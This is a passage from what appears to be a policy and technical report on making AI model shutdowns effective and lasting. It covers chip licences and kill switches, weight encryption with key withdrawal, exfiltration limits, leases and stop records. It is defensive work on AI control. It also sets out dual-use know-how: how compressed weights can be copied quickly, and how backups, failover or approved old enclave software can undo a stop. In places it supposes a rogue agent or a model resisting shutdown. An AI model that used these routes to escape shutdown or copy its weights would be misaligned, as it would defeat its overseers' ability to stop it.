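Raising k makes theft harder, but it also means that fewer people are needed to stop every chip, whether they refuse to sign or can't be reached. Petrie's earlier paper suggests requiring signatures from perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, so any four could halt all the licensed computing. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of a related idea, multiparty approval of training runs, or settled what should happen when one party does not respond. With a deadman's switch,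 failing to respond has the same effect as refusing.

Whoever controls the keys has power over everyone who depends on the chips, including hospitals, universities and foreign governments. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets a few chip-producing countries disable other states' computers. Dividing the keys among governments would give each less power to grant permission, but a small group could still withhold it.

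A developer could avoid much of this conflict by licensing only its own accelerators. That would make the chips less useful to thieves and give the developer another way to stop its model. It would not help if the developer refused to act, unless a regulator or another independent party also had to sign the licenses.

### NVIDIA's opposition

In August 2025, NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. NVIDIA argues that built-in kill switches would create single points of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems use its chips, so a malicious shutdown could do serious harm. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and prefers software that customers control.

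NVIDIA cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while giving the government a way to read the messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and users lost confidence. Unlike the Clipper chip, Petrie's blocks would not give the authoriser access to a customer's data, and their design could be public. They also have no "off" command for a hacker to send. But a hacker who disabled the signing system would eventually stop the chips anyway, so the authoriser could still be a single point of failure. A quorum, backup keys and longer licences would reduce that risk without removing it.

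The argument for customer control is weaker when the customer is the problem, because a thief could turn off an optional feature. It would be reasonable, though, to leave the blocks out of chips for scanners and radar. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end datacentre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could be fairly narrow. It would still affect hospitals that rent computing in those datacentres.

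NVIDIA's public tone had changed by 3 December 2026, when its chief executive testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the government sets policy and that NVIDIA's responsibility is "to comply fully". He also promoted Fleet Intelligence, the company's technology for detecting and preventing chip smuggling. The statement does not mention kill switches, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the objection.

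### How close the technology and the law are

Ansari rates 20 proposed hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Ansari puts off-switches built into chips under "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement has the same technical rating, but Ansari considers it politically speculative because of objections from other countries. Ansari rates attestation that builds on existing commercial security features as near-term, which suggests that some form of firmware licensing could arrive sooner.

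Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely enough. Work that started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, older chips would keep running without a licence.

Rapid growth would make those older chips a small share of the total. Petrie cites Emberson and Owen's finding that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips is doubling every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, the older ones would provide only about 4% of the total after four years. But apart from those that had worn out, they would still provide as much computing power as all NVIDIA chips did when the first blocks arrived. That might be too little to compete with the largest new training runs, but it would be ample for running a stolen model.

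No US bill close to passing would require an off-switch. The Chip Security Act, which is mainly meant to detect smuggling, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the government up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help verify whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, and periodic inspections or location checks could be enough. The Center for AI Safety, which supports location checks, argues that they would not create a kill switch. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in US datacentres.

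Congress may soon pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills, and that the defence bill's text could appear within days.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who cosponsored the act, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to the designs described here, but if the system checked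 the licence only at connection, a chip already running could continue after the authoriser withdrew permission.

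## Locking the weights so that a stopped model cannot restart

Most accelerators today need no licence to run, so a model can restart on other machines after a shutdown if somebody still has its weights. A power cut doesn't erase copies on disks, in backups or in the caches that help servers load a model quickly. To make a shutdown last, operators have to prevent anyone from loading these copies.

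Finding and deleting every copy of a model's weights would be slow, and nobody could be sure of having found them all. Encryption makes it easier to prevent a restart, because an encrypted file of a terabyte or more is useless without its key, which may be only 32 bytes long. By withholding the key, operators can lock every encrypted copy at once, including copies they have forgotten about.

### From an encrypted file to a running replica

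The weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for calculating directly on encrypted data are not yet practical for AI inference. Confidential computing therefore keeps the readable weights in an enclave, an environment whose memory the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, even the operating system.

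The sequence below combines that paper's reference design with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and adds a stop order at the end:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key service.
2. The developer writes a release policy that lists the approved hardware, firmware and software.
3. When a site starts a replica, a verifier sends it a nonce. The hardware returns a signed attestation report that includes the nonce and describes the processor, the GPU and the software they have loaded.
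4. The verifier compares the report with the policy. It refuses if, for example, the firmware is unexpected or a security feature is off.
5. If the report passes, the key service decrypts the data key and sends it to the enclave in a form that only that enclave can read.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the replica starts work.
7. On a stop order, people withdraw the key by making the key service refuse all further requests for that model. Every later attempt to start a replica then fails at step 5.

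The protected area must include both the main processor and the accelerator. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own confidential-computing features. Others depend on the main processor to guard their connection to it, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight".

Companies can already buy this technology. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* announce the first general release of its confidential-computing design for H100 and H200 systems. The AI developer Cohere says in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that it runs customers' models in such enclaves. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to that of unencrypted models, though NVIDIA is describing its own product.

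### Replicas that already have the key

Withdrawing the key does not stop a replica that is already running. As NVIDIA explains in an article on confidential computing, attestation is typically a one-time event at startup. Once the weights are in accelerator memory, the replica no longer needs the key and runs until someone halts it or cuts its power.

If operators only withdrew the key, the model would stop running gradually, as its replicas crashed or restarted for maintenance. If replicas restarted at random, once every 30 days on average, half of them would still be running about three weeks after the order. Operators should therefore withdraw the key first and then halt the replicas, so that none can restart.

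The software inside the enclave should also erase the data key once the weights have loaded. If it kept the key, or a spare decrypted copy of the weights in the server's protected memory, it could restart the model without contacting the key service. A time-limited lease would go further by requiring each site to renew its permission at regular intervals.

Under confidential computing, the infrastructure operator can still shut down the machines it runs. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator cannot read the weights or the keys, but it can turn the machine off, block its network or refuse to launch the model. Cohere's *Security Model* also says that the operator can stop or restart the environment. A lasting shutdown therefore needs both the operator, which can halt the replicas, and the key holder, which can prevent them from restarting.

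This arrangement would have helped the developer in the Brown University example, which had licensed its weights to a firm and then could not stop the firm's rogue agent. NVIDIA's reference design for models on customers' premises is meant to keep the weights under the model provider's exclusive control. With such a system, the developer could have refused to release the key for any new replica. It would still have needed the colocation landlord to cut power to the replicas already running. The firm had also trained the model further, so the developer would have needed to control the key to the modified version too.

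### Who can release the key

Anyone who can change the release policy can undo a stop order. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service, and the choice affects who can change the policy.

The key service of the cloud company that hosts the model is the most convenient choice, but it would fail the independence test because an AI agent with the developer's administrative rights could decrypt the weights with a simple policy edit. An attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could do the same.

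A developer can instead run the key service on its own machine. This removes the cloud account as a weak point, but the developer then has to build a secure service, check attestation reports correctly and protect a connection over an outside network.

The third option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This protects best against theft but makes a shutdown more complicated. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key service might have to keep its keys in the memory of an enclave that is always on. Cutting the power would then erase the keys, which could make a temporary stop permanent, so developers would need a protected backup. They would also need to build an authenticated stop command into the enclave's software from the start, because the design keeps administrators out.

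For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a replica needs to load. Operators would then only have to leave it offline to follow a stop order. This would suit a model with a few internal replicas better than a large public service, where some replica is nearly always starting.

The developer also has to remove old enclave software from the release policy. If it retires a version because of a security flaw but leaves that version on the approved list, an attacker could run the flawed version to obtain the key. Logs of key releases show where replicas have started, so operators can tell which machines they need to check.

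### Locking or destroying the weights

Deleting every copy of the key makes all the weights encrypted with it permanently unreadable, as long as the encryption remains secure. This is much faster than wiping disks, and it also works on stolen encrypted files. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves could keep encrypted weights until someone finds a way to decrypt them. The weaknesses in current cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make that risk harder to dismiss.

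Destroying the key, like deleting the weights, cannot be undone after a false alarm. It might also breach the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights, if Congress passed the bill.

A reversible lock avoids both problems. The key service stops releasing the key, and a backup of the key is split among n holders under a quorum like the one for chip-signing keys, so any k of them can rebuild it. With a suitable splitting method, fewer than k shares reveal nothing about the key, but if fewer than k shares survive, nobody can read the weights again.

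The choice of k greatly affects the risk of losing the weights. Suppose five holders each have an independent 5% chance of losing their share. If all five shares are needed, the chance of losing the weights is about 23%. If any three are enough, it falls to about 0.12%, but three people acting together can restart the model. At least some of the holders should therefore work for different organisations, since a single manager could put pressure on three employees of the same company.

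Locking seems the better first response because people can still destroy the key later. Developers could also use a separate key for each site's copy, which would let them destroy the copy at a compromised site while keeping a locked master copy elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against protecting too many copies with one key anyway, because a single theft would expose them all.

### Copies outside the lock

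Withdrawing a key has no effect on copies of the weights that are encrypted with a different key or not encrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* deals only with protecting weights during inference, and warns that insecure backups could defeat that protection.

| Copy | Why it exists | Does withdrawing the serving key lock it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Training usually ends outside protected memory | No, unless the developer encrypts or destroys them |
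| Training checkpoints | They let training resume after a fault | Only if they use the same key |
| Server caches | They make replicas start faster | Yes, if the cache holds only encrypted weights |
| Disaster-recovery backups | They protect against fire or equipment failure | Yes, if encrypted, but a backup of the key service could restore access |
| A partner's cloud copy | The partner serves the model to its own customers | Only if the partner depends on the same key service |
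| Fine-tuned versions | Somebody has adapted the model to a task | Only if they need the same key or the locked original |

The original weights are a weak point because they normally exist in readable form before the developer encrypts them for deployment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable copy right after encryption or doing the final training inside an enclave. Destroying the copy is simpler, but researchers may still want to use it.

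Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save during training. An early one may be of little use, but one from the last days of training could be almost as capable as the finished model. A stop order that covers only the released version would leave that late checkpoint available.

Disaster-recovery backups are designed to restore lost data, so they can also undo a lock. If engineers restore last month's copy of the key service, they may bring back a deleted key or the policy in force before the stop order. Developers should therefore rehearse a recovery while a model is locked and check that it stays locked.

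Partners need the same controls as the developer. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security measures requires third-party partners to have equivalent protections, including audit logs and access approval for model deployments. These protections should help prevent theft of the weights, but for a shutdown, the developer also needs to know whether a partner could load the model without the developer's permission.

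Some fine-tuned versions are small files of adjustments that work only with the original weights, so locking the original also locks them. Others are complete sets of weights that run on their own. The company that made one of these may count as its owner and hold the key, and then the original developer cannot lock it.

An inventory would help if it listed every copy of the weights, where each is stored and which key opens it. The inventory could never be complete if the developer had published the weights.

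### Limits on outgoing data

Encryption also fails once somebody has copied the decrypted weights out of a site. Scher and Thiergart suggest that keeping the weights inside a datacentre and watching it closely is a promising way to monitor every copy of a deployed model. Limits on outgoing data help keep the weights inside because weights are usually much larger than the answers a model sends to users.

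Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks like attempted theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for an attacker to copy the weights before somebody noticed.

The minimum copying time is easy to calculate. A file of S bytes contains 8S bits, so if an attacker can compress it by a factor of c and send B bits per second, copying takes

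t = 8S / (cB)

A 1-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it would take 8,000 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, or 800,000 seconds at 10 megabits per second.

| Outgoing limit | No compression | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |

Leading developers do not disclose the sizes of their weight files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters would take up 1 TB, and one with 3 trillion would take up 6 TB.

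The compression factors come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. In their main test, Brown and colleagues reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After the repair, it scored only 1.6% lower on a standard knowledge test. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

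The 100-fold figure is less certain. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, but for the most extreme case, a model with 70 billion parameters, they measured the error in the weights without testing the repaired model. Developers also often serve models already compressed, so a thief has less to gain from compressing them further. Even so, a developer would be unwise to set a limit that assumes an attacker must send the full file.

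Faster copying also gives defenders less time to notice. If they have a 1% chance of detecting a theft each day, a theft that takes 200 days has a 13% chance of succeeding. Compressing the file by a factor of 16 shortens the theft to 12.5 days and raises its chance of success to 88%.

A busy site cannot set its limit very low. In the earlier example, one replica sent 40 kilobytes of text per second. At that rate, copying a 1 TB file would take more than nine months. But a site with 1,000 such replicas needs 320 Mbit/s for its normal answers, and an attacker who used all of that capacity could copy the file in about seven hours.

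Developers could tighten the limit by compressing the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that limiting the data leaving a datacentre to 10 gigabytes also limits theft to 10 gigabytes, and that weights are generally harder to compress than text. It suggests that the most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full response for the user. But a 1 TB model compressed 100-fold would fit in 10 gigabytes, so the total limit for a model of this size would need to be lower.

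Another defence is to check whether a model's answers contain hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a system that would lengthen a two-day theft to more than a year. A developer could have the system hold back a suspicious answer and generate another, but it would not prevent theft by other routes.

Network limits cannot stop somebody from carrying out a disk. Anthropic also requires employees who need access to weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. Their access expires automatically. The company designed its 2025 standard to resist groups such as criminals and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or attackers working for governments.

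### RAND's security levels and their successors

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report that gave the field a common scale. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, the report identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five security levels, from SL1 for opportunistic criminals to SL5 for the best-resourced governments. For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommended confidential computing when available, with protection against physical attacks and keys that stay inside the enclave.

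Developers and policymakers still use RAND's scale, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed draft for its highest level, SL5. It sets out requirements for withstanding an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. The draft is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

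The draft would keep weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Hardware would limit the data leaving each enclave, even if monitoring failed, and larger transfers would have to be carried out on encrypted disks. Software therefore couldn't quickly send the weights to another site, which would make it much harder for a stopped model to restart there. The draft also calls for continuous attestation, which could reveal a change made after startup.

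These rules suit a powerful model that a company uses internally, but not a public service, because this first draft prohibits external network connections. It also leaves out measures aimed specifically at a model that tries to copy itself, although many defences against spies would also help with that.

According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had focused on how much isolation would slow down work, and had not given the prototypes matching physical security. Anthropic has since added datacentre security to a group of goals with a target date of July 2027.

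The company has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. This could help operators detect a replaced or altered model, but it would not lock the original. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a study of using confidential computing throughout research and development as a candidate project. The company chose two other projects in April 2026, so protection may arrive later for training than for inference.

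In 2024, OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, The Decoder reported. Current hardware does not fully meet the SL5 draft's version of that idea. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of NVIDIA's technology, calls the technology a major step forward but finds that it does not always protect the information surrounding the encrypted data. The technology's proprietary parts also make independent analysis difficult.

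Physical weaknesses matter most when the people holding the machines are trying to keep the model running. If they could extract the weights from protected memory, they would no longer need the key. Encryption therefore protects the weights better in a guarded datacentre than on equipment an adversary controls. Better hardware may also take years, because chip companies have to design the protections into new accelerators.

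Even a secure lock would not prevent someone from training a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the original framework to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, listing 44 ways to attack them and adding five new security levels. Unlike weights, these insights are not in one file that a developer can encrypt, and some are simple enough to pass on in a brief conversation.

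## Stopping a model that is served from many places

A key service can lock a model only at the sites that depend on it, and someone still has to halt the replicas already running. Halting them is fairly simple when the developer runs every site. But in 2026, leading models also run in other companies' clouds and on customers' premises, and smaller ones run on phones and laptops, so who can halt a replica depends on where it runs.

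### Who can halt each replica

Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists regional service in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, and only Amazon's cloud, AWS, covers all four. AWS (2026) announced in September that it also offers Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work.

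AWS (2026) describes two ways for its customers to reach Claude. AWS runs the replicas behind Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic runs those behind Claude Platform on AWS, where AWS handles only logins, access permissions and billing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* warns that requests to the second service may run on Anthropic's primary cloud and that the data may not stay in AWS. An order for Amazon to halt every Claude replica in its datacentres could therefore miss some that customers reach through an Amazon account.

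The other clouds divide the work differently. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe Google's Vertex AI as hosted and managed by Google, so Google would have to halt those replicas. In Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic hosts the model and Microsoft runs the address that customers call. Microsoft could block its customers' requests, but Anthropic would have to halt the replicas.

Customers often don't know where a request runs. Anthropic's global endpoints send each request to a region with free capacity, while its regional endpoints keep requests in one area and may cost more. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* describes a similar global system that can use supported commercial regions worldwide. According to AWS, the list of possible destinations grows as it adds regions.

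A list of the sites serving a model can become outdated within weeks. Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* (2026), a Japanese technical article, found Fable 5 active in two Bedrock regions on 10 June and in five on 1 July. Only one region was active on both dates.

Some customers want the model in their own building. Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud for this purpose. Shirodkar (2025), the executive in charge of the product, described it as scaling from a single server to hundreds of racks. In the connected version, Gemini runs on hardware that Google manages and attaches to the customer's network, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. Google could presumably halt those replicas remotely while the connection works.

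The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud needs no connection to Google. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that customers host, control and manage it themselves, so Google would have to ask them to halt a model running there. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singaporean government agencies among the early users. Cirrascale, a datacentre company, also offers Gemini in both versions, which may add another party that has to act.

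On a phone or laptop, the owner can close the program or turn off the device. The developer could remove a small model through a software update, perhaps with the device maker's help, but the model would stay on any device that was offline or had updates turned off.

| Where the model runs | Who can halt a replica | Does the developer need help? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer, or the cloud company that owns the machines | Not usually |
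| Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI | The cloud company | Yes, unless the developer is also the cloud company |
| Claude Platform on AWS or in Microsoft's Foundry | Anthropic | Not to halt replicas |
| Connected hardware on a customer's premises | Supplier that manages it, or the customer | Not while the connection works |
| Air-gapped hardware on a customer's premises | The customer or its datacentre company | Yes |
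| Phones and laptops | The owner | Yes |

### Withdrawing one model from several companies

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 tested some of these arrangements, although it required Anthropic to suspend access to two models, not to halt the machines. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 8:50 p.m. (IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). At 9:26 p.m., AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026).

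Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute through Anthropic's own API. The script received its last answer at 9:57 p.m., and its next call failed at 9:59. His access lasted 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and more than an hour after the status page announced the suspension. If the reported 90-minute limit began when the order arrived, he still had access about three hours after the deadline.

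Anthropic may have spent much of that time reading the order, deciding how to comply and contacting partners, so the delay is a poor measure of how fast its systems can act. The log also covers only one user, and others may have lost access at different times. Even so, it shows that officials shouldn't treat an announcement as proof that a model has stopped.

Companies that pass requests on to Claude had to update their products too. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant, and Vercel announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had suspended the model on its gateway, which connects customers to many models. When the government lifted the order, Anthropic restored its own services first, and the partner clouds were to follow, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026).

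All of these companies cooperated, but in a faster emergency a partner might dispute the order or have nobody available to carry it out. Developers could reduce this risk by contractually requiring partners to halt replicas within a set time. AWS notes that Anthropic already attaches extra safety-review and access policies to Fable 5.1 wherever another company offers it.

### Sending an order or withholding a lease

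Suppose a developer sends a stop order to N sites, and each site obeys with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is

P = pᴺ

If each site independently obeys a shutdown order 99% of the time, an order to 10 sites stops all of them about 90% of the time, but an order to 100 sites stops all of them only about 37% of the time. On average, one of the 100 keeps running. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 100, the developer would need each site to fail only about once in 10,000 orders.

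Repeating the shutdown order helps if the failures are temporary. If a site has an independent 1% chance of missing each of two orders, it misses both once in 10,000 times. But if the site missed the first order because its connection is down, it will probably miss the second as well.

A lease, or time-limited permission to serve the model, lets the operator stop the model without contacting the site. A program at each site counts down the remaining time and requests a renewal from an authoriser before the lease expires. If no renewal arrives, including when the site has lost contact with the authoriser, the program halts the replicas and erases the weights and the key from memory, and the key service blocks the model from being loaded again.

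The timing works the same way for leases as for chip licences. If each site has a 60-minute lease that is renewed every 30 minutes, withholding renewal stops every compliant site within an hour, and the service can keep running for at least 30 minutes if the authoriser is unavailable.

| Lease | Renewed every | Compliant sites stop after | Authoriser outage the service can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
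| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4 to 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 55 to 60 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 8 hours | 1 hour | 7 to 8 hours | 7 hours |
| 30 days | 7 days | 23 to 30 days | 23 days |

An 8-hour lease renewed every hour would have outlasted OpenAI's four-hour outage in 2024 and Facebook's six-hour outage in 2021, but it could also leave a dangerous model running for up to eight hours after renewals stop.

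Using both methods makes this choice easier. In the example above, an order would stop about 99 of the 100 sites immediately, and the lease would later stop the site that missed the order. The developer could then accept a longer lease, because usually only one or two sites would keep running until it expired.

Leases remove the need to reach a site, but the countdown program can still fail. If it has a 1% chance of failing at each site, independently of the others, the chance that withholding renewal stops all 100 sites is again about 37%. If the shutdown order and the countdown also fail independently of each other, using both raises the chance to about 99%.

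The countdown also needs a clock that neither the model nor the site's operator can turn back. The countdown should start when the site requests the renewal, because otherwise a delayed reply would extend the lease.

### Why sites may fail together

All these figures assume that failures at different sites are unrelated. Sites often run the same software and accept commands from the same control plane, so one fault can affect all of them.

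Sending shutdown orders through a shared command system makes a complete stop more likely, but it also makes a complete failure much more likely. Suppose a system serving 100 sites fails 1% of the time and nothing else can go wrong. The chance that all 100 sites stop is 99%, compared with 37% if each site had an independent 1% chance of failing. But when the shared system fails, all 100 sites keep running. With independent failures, the chance that ten or more keep running is less than one in ten million.

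A Google datacentre in London had a failure of this kind in October 2026, according to Google Cloud (2026). Its grid supply failed while a second supply line was disconnected for repairs. The site had two controllers for starting its generators, in case one broke. Both ran identical logic and read the same sensors, which showed voltage on the disconnected line, so neither started the generators. The batteries ran out within minutes.

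A second copy of an off-switch could fail in the same way as the first, so a stop order and a lease provide the most protection when they use different software, credentials and networks. Even then, a model trying to stay on might attack both at once, and the 99% figure does not apply to that case.

### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, one bad record disrupted Google Cloud in every region, according to Google's incident report, which is reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Each region runs Service Control, a service that checks whether requests are authorised and within the customer's quota. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy record with blank fields entered Service Control's database. The database copied the record around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

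Google had added the faulty code two weeks earlier, along with a "red button" for turning it off. The company had released the code one region at a time, but this didn't expose the fault because no policy record had yet triggered the code.

| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within seconds | The bad record reached every region |
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers began investigating |
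| Within 10 minutes | They had found the cause and started preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to send out |
| Within 40 minutes | It had reached every region, and recovery began |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovered in the largest affected regions |

Google had built the button in advance, but it still took about 15 minutes to prepare and another 15 to spread. It turned off one piece of code, not an AI model, so these times are only a rough guide to a model shutdown. They suggest that a developer should measure how long a global switch takes rather than assume it is instant.

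Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on. Engineers usually prevent this by making each program wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure, but Service Control didn't have this safeguard. Google had to limit how many copies started at once and send some traffic to other databases. Google's preliminary timeline, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), shows the other regions recovering only after about two hours, well after the button had reached them.

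The slow recovery matters for AI mainly after a false alarm or an authoriser outage, when many sites try to restart together. If 1,000 replicas each had to load a 1-terabyte file from storage that can send 1 terabit per second, loading them all would take at least 2.2 hours, although copies stored at each site would shorten this. Delaying each site's restart by a random amount would also keep the sites from overloading the key service.

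The outage also took down Google's public status page, so the company didn't post its first report for about an hour. Some customers had no warning because their monitoring ran on Google Cloud too.

### How failover undoes a stop

Failover moves work from broken machines to working ones. Engineers build it so that customers hardly notice when a datacentre fails, but the same software could restore a model that people had deliberately stopped.

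The London power cut shows how this could happen. The affected datacentre served one of three zones, or separately run groups of machines, in Google's London region. Its machines lost power at 7:00 a.m. on 20 October, and nine minutes later traffic began moving automatically to the other two zones. One Google service started sending new jobs elsewhere within about a minute. Another replaced its lost machines with ones in the neighbouring zones. Power returned to the datacentre's halls at 8:20, and by 8:40 the control software was rescheduling jobs there.

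Google was trying to restore ordinary cloud services. If people had cut the power to stop a model, the same recovery steps could have moved its users to other replicas, started replacements and brought back the originals when the power returned.

Cancelling the work first might not have helped. Google reports that jobs in the failed zone did not respond to cancellation requests until the zone came back. A stop order sent during a power cut could likewise miss the machines that are off, and they might then restart the model when power returns.

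Failover is limited by the spare capacity at other sites. The neighbouring London zones ran short of capacity, which caused delays and errors, and some failovers failed. If every other site is full, shutting down one site will reduce the number of replicas, but the rest will keep running, and other customers at the remaining sites may get worse service.

Engineers also route around emergency shutdowns. When a fire at another company's datacentre in Delhi forced staff to cut power to network equipment in June 2026, Google rerouted traffic through other locations and added capacity in Chennai. That was the right response to a fire, but an operator could easily respond the same way to a shutdown whose purpose nobody had explained.

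Customers can add another layer of failover by running work on several platforms and switching between them. According to Anthropic's documentation, this is possible because Claude Platform on AWS has separate capacity from both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API. An agent program that loses access to Claude on one platform might switch to the same model on another within seconds.

### Recording that the model must stay off

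To prevent these restarts, people need to leave a lasting record that the model must stay off, and the control plane has to obey it. Stopping each replica isn't enough, because to the control plane a deliberate stop can look the same as a crash. A recorded stop state could work as follows:

1. Authorised people sign a record that marks the model, and every version that depends on it, as stopped. The record has a higher serial number than any earlier one.
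2. The developer sends the record to every control plane, including those of its cloud partners, and each stores it permanently.
3. Each control plane turns off automatic scaling and failover for the model, then halts its replicas.
4. Any program that starts replicas checks the record first. If it can't find a current record that permits the model, it does nothing.
5. A machine that was off or out of contact makes the same check before it loads any weights.
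6. To restart the model, authorised people sign a new record with a higher serial number.

The serial number helps engineers reject an old permission restored from a backup. As in Guillotine, restarting could require approval from more people than stopping does.

Every way of starting the model must check the record. A check in the automatic scaler would achieve little if an engineer's test script or a disaster-recovery tool could start replicas without one. The model must not be able to edit the record or the programs that read it. The key service should also make its own check, so that a faulty control plane could start a replica but couldn't load the weights.

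The load balancer should also check the record before it forwards a request. A shared component at that point can disrupt a very large service. In February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter used by all Gemini models caused errors for nearly two hours on Google's global endpoint and in several US regions. A deliberate block there would cut off users quickly, and operators could then halt the replicas behind it.

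A stop check should block requests when it fails, because otherwise somebody could restart a stopped model by breaking the check. After its 2025 outage, Google decided that Service Control should fail open, letting requests through. This is sensible for quotas, because serving a few extra requests does little harm. The quota check and the stop check therefore need separate software.

A stop check that fails closed could cause a global outage, since one fault in it would block every site. Sites can reduce this risk by storing the latest permission and relying on it for a limited time. The permission is then a lease, and its length again determines how long the service can run without the authoriser.

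Google also promised to spread global changes gradually, with time to catch mistakes, but some stop orders are too urgent for that. Developers could give stop orders a short, fixed format that can only turn a named model off, and gradually roll out permissions to restart. A mistaken order would still interrupt the service, but it would be less likely to crash the control plane. Developers should also practise stop orders on a minor model, because the code that failed at Google had never run during the rollout.

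### Designs that keep a stop feasible

A developer can make a stop easier by choosing where its models run. Each choice makes the service worse in some way.

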